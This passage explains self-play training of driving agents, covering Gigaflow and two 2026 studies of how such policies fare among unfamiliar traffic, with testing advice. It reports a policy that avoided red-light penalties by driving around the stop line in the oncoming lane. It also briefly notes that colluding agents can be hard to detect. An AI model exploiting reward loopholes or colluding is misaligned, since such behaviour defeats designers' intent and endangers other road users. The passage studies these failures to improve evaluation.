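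Many tasks also fall outside the theorem. With three racers, an equilibrium policy can do worse than its equilibrium result. In the grid-crossing game, a collision hurts both agents, so their rewards don't sum to zero. Always going straight is part of one equilibrium in that game, but not if both agents do it. Road traffic also involves more than two agents and rewards that don't sum to zero.

### Learning to drive among copies

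The best evidence that self-play agents can cope with agents they didn't train with comes from driving. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, or about 9,500 years of driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human driving.

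In Gigaflow, a single network of six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. Agents are rewarded for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weight on each term varies at random from agent to agent, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each agent receives its own weights as an input but not those of the others, so it has to cope with many kinds of driver even though they all share its network. This variety comes from the varied rewards rather than from training agents separately, as AlphaStar's league did.

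Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, three driving benchmarks it hadn't trained on. It scored higher on each than the best earlier system designed for that benchmark. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, all of which they attributed to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. The researchers assigned the blame themselves, but even the total collision rate in Waymax was only about 0.4%.

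These are good results against unfamiliar traffic. The maps were new, and the other vehicles followed hand-written rules and drove differently from the policy's training partners. But the benchmark traffic wasn't designed to exploit the policy, and vehicles in two of the benchmarks used versions of the same rule for following the car in front.

In the study, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. But every vehicle in the test used the same trained policy, with its reward weights set to prioritise safety. The result is strong evidence that the policy drives consistently in familiar conditions, but it shows little about how it would fare among human drivers.

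This consistency took a great deal of training. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After a billion steps of experience, only cars on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged. After 100 billion, every car got through in all 100 test runs. An evaluator who tested the policy at 10 billion steps would have found the skill unreliable and had no formula for predicting when it would become reliable.

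### When the other drivers change

Two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues selected 1,000 recorded situations with a lot of interaction, such as merges and blocked lanes, and varied the policy that controlled the surrounding traffic. A driver scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table gives average scores.

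| Driver being tested | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Traffic that imitates people | Replayed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.53 | 46.69 | 48.50 | 38.81 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 33.29 | 27.72 | 36.20 | 37.65 |
| Simple rules | 20.52 | 15.05 | 15.70 | 12.13 |
| Rules with short-term prediction | 29.06 | 23.99 | 30.43 | 20.60 |

In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the self-play policy's score falls by 22% in rule-based traffic and by 35% among replayed recordings, in which the other cars don't react. They conclude that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training opponents. But the score of the simple rule-based driver, which had no training opponents, falls by 27% and 41%, so much of the drop may occur because some traffic is harder for almost any driver.

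The imitation driver gives stronger support for the claim that familiarity with the traffic matters. It scored higher among replayed human drivers than in self-play traffic, while the self-play policy scored much lower among the human drivers than in its own traffic. Even so, the self-play policy beat the other three drivers in every kind of traffic. It trained with a single simple reward, without Gigaflow's random weights, so the result may not apply to policies trained with more varied drivers.

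The self-play policy did better when combined with a rule-based planner. The planner drives until all of its proposed moves fail a check, then the policy takes over, with a further check on its actions. The combined system scored 54.09 in traffic that imitates people and 41.66 in traffic replayed from recordings.

The second study tried to build on Gigaflow's approach for use in a real city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and at most 630 years of driving experience. On one set of CARLA routes, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Unfamiliar maps and differences in how CARLA defines a violation account for part of the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of new opponents alone.

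Some failures did involve other drivers. The policy would pull out to pass a car while another was coming the other way. It and the oncoming car would both brake, and then neither would give way. During training, the oncoming car would have used the same policy and might have made room. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate as a likely cause of the low scores.

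Another failure was an unplanned tactic for running red lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. As far as the researchers know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in a very similar way, yet its policy committed very few red-light violations. The reward made the loophole possible, but something else in training must have determined whether the policy used it.

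Designers were better at predicting the effects of changing the reward weights. Sisask and colleagues also gave each agent a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. At least one agent with a penalty below 0.1 was involved in 49% of crashes, compared with the roughly 19% expected if crashes were unrelated to the penalty. The penalty for hitting the edge of the road also worked in the expected direction up to about 0.25, but raising it further made no difference. An observer could therefore have predicted which agents would crash more often, but would have needed the measurements to know how much more often.

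### Being predictable to other people

Drivers benefit when others can predict who will go first, unlike a penalty taker, who benefits when the goalkeeper can't predict the shot. Self-play doesn't necessarily produce this predictability, because agents learn to coordinate with each other by whatever convention emerges.

Sisask and colleagues tested one such convention. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side road had a stop line, which in their map means "give way". No pair collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy, and the outcome changed in only one situation. The policy was evidently using something else to determine which car went first, such as their positions or speeds.

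The policy looks safe in this test because both drivers follow the same convention. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and would often be wrong. The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it let them go first 85% of the time, usually by driving behind them, and cut in front the other 15%.

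*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this gap between self-play and human conventions as a main obstacle to real-world use, and warns that reward-maximising policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people. It rewards agents for behaving as a model of human driving would. Sisask and colleagues suggest explicit rewards for following traffic rules, or training on some human data as in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). These approaches aim for behaviour that people can anticipate, but that behaviour can no longer be said to have emerged entirely without human guidance.

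### Language models as competitors

Researchers have also begun to apply self-play to language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains them on zero-sum games that last many turns and claims that this encourages reasoning. If so, competition can develop a general skill as well as tactics for one game. The hide-and-seek agents' skills, by contrast, transferred only weakly. Better reasoning wouldn't make the models' tactics easier to predict, because it may also lead them to moves that their designers didn't consider.

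Any agent that learns the best response to its training partners could come to depend on their habits, including a language model trained against copies of itself. But the evidence from football and racing applies only partly to language models. A language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may supply both tactics and conventions, much as recorded games did for AlphaStar. Its opponent can also say almost anything, so testers can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet.

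Outside games, agents seldom face a single opponent with exactly opposite interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures among groups of advanced agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and its case studies include drivers that fail to coordinate with partners they haven't met. Each kind of failure needs its own test. Two cars that brake and then wait for each other have miscoordinated without any conflict, and training an attacker to beat one of them might never reveal the problem. Collusion is even harder to detect from results, because the agents involved may all appear to be doing well.

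### What to test before deployment

Since tactics can depend on chance events early in training, designers need to train the same system several times and compare the results. If agents find a loophole in one run out of five, the other four runs are not good evidence that the reward is sound. Designers also need to keep checking as training continues, because new tactics can appear long after behaviour seems to have settled, as they did in hide-and-seek.

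Testing under familiar conditions mainly requires many trials. The 100 successful runs on the blocked highway are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 3.6%, using the same 95% interval as before. To lower that limit to one failure in 1,000, a tester would need almost 3,700 runs without a failure. Simulators make that many runs practical, but only for the conditions they simulate.

To learn how an agent will behave against new opponents, testers need opponents that had no part in its training, not more runs against the same ones. These should include agents from other runs, rule-based agents and, where it is safe, people. Testers should report the result for each kind of opponent separately, because an average can obscure a weak result. The self-play driver in the table averages 48.4 across the four kinds of traffic but scores 38.81 among replayed human drivers. Tests should also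 include erratic opponents, since an unfamiliar, weaker rival caused a racing drone to crash.

If someone might want to defeat the agent, testers should train attackers against the final version and report how much computing the attackers used, since a failed attack is weak evidence if little effort went into it. Retraining the agent to fix a weakness creates a new policy, so testers should then repeat all of these tests. Bansal's runner lost to ordinary blockers after it had learned to beat an unusual one.

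Hiding an input is an easy addition to any of these tests. Before the researchers in Tartu removed the stop lines, a car that waited at one appeared to be obeying it. They plan to use their policy only in Tartu, so they can give it an accurate map of every junction, but they can't choose which other drivers it will meet there.
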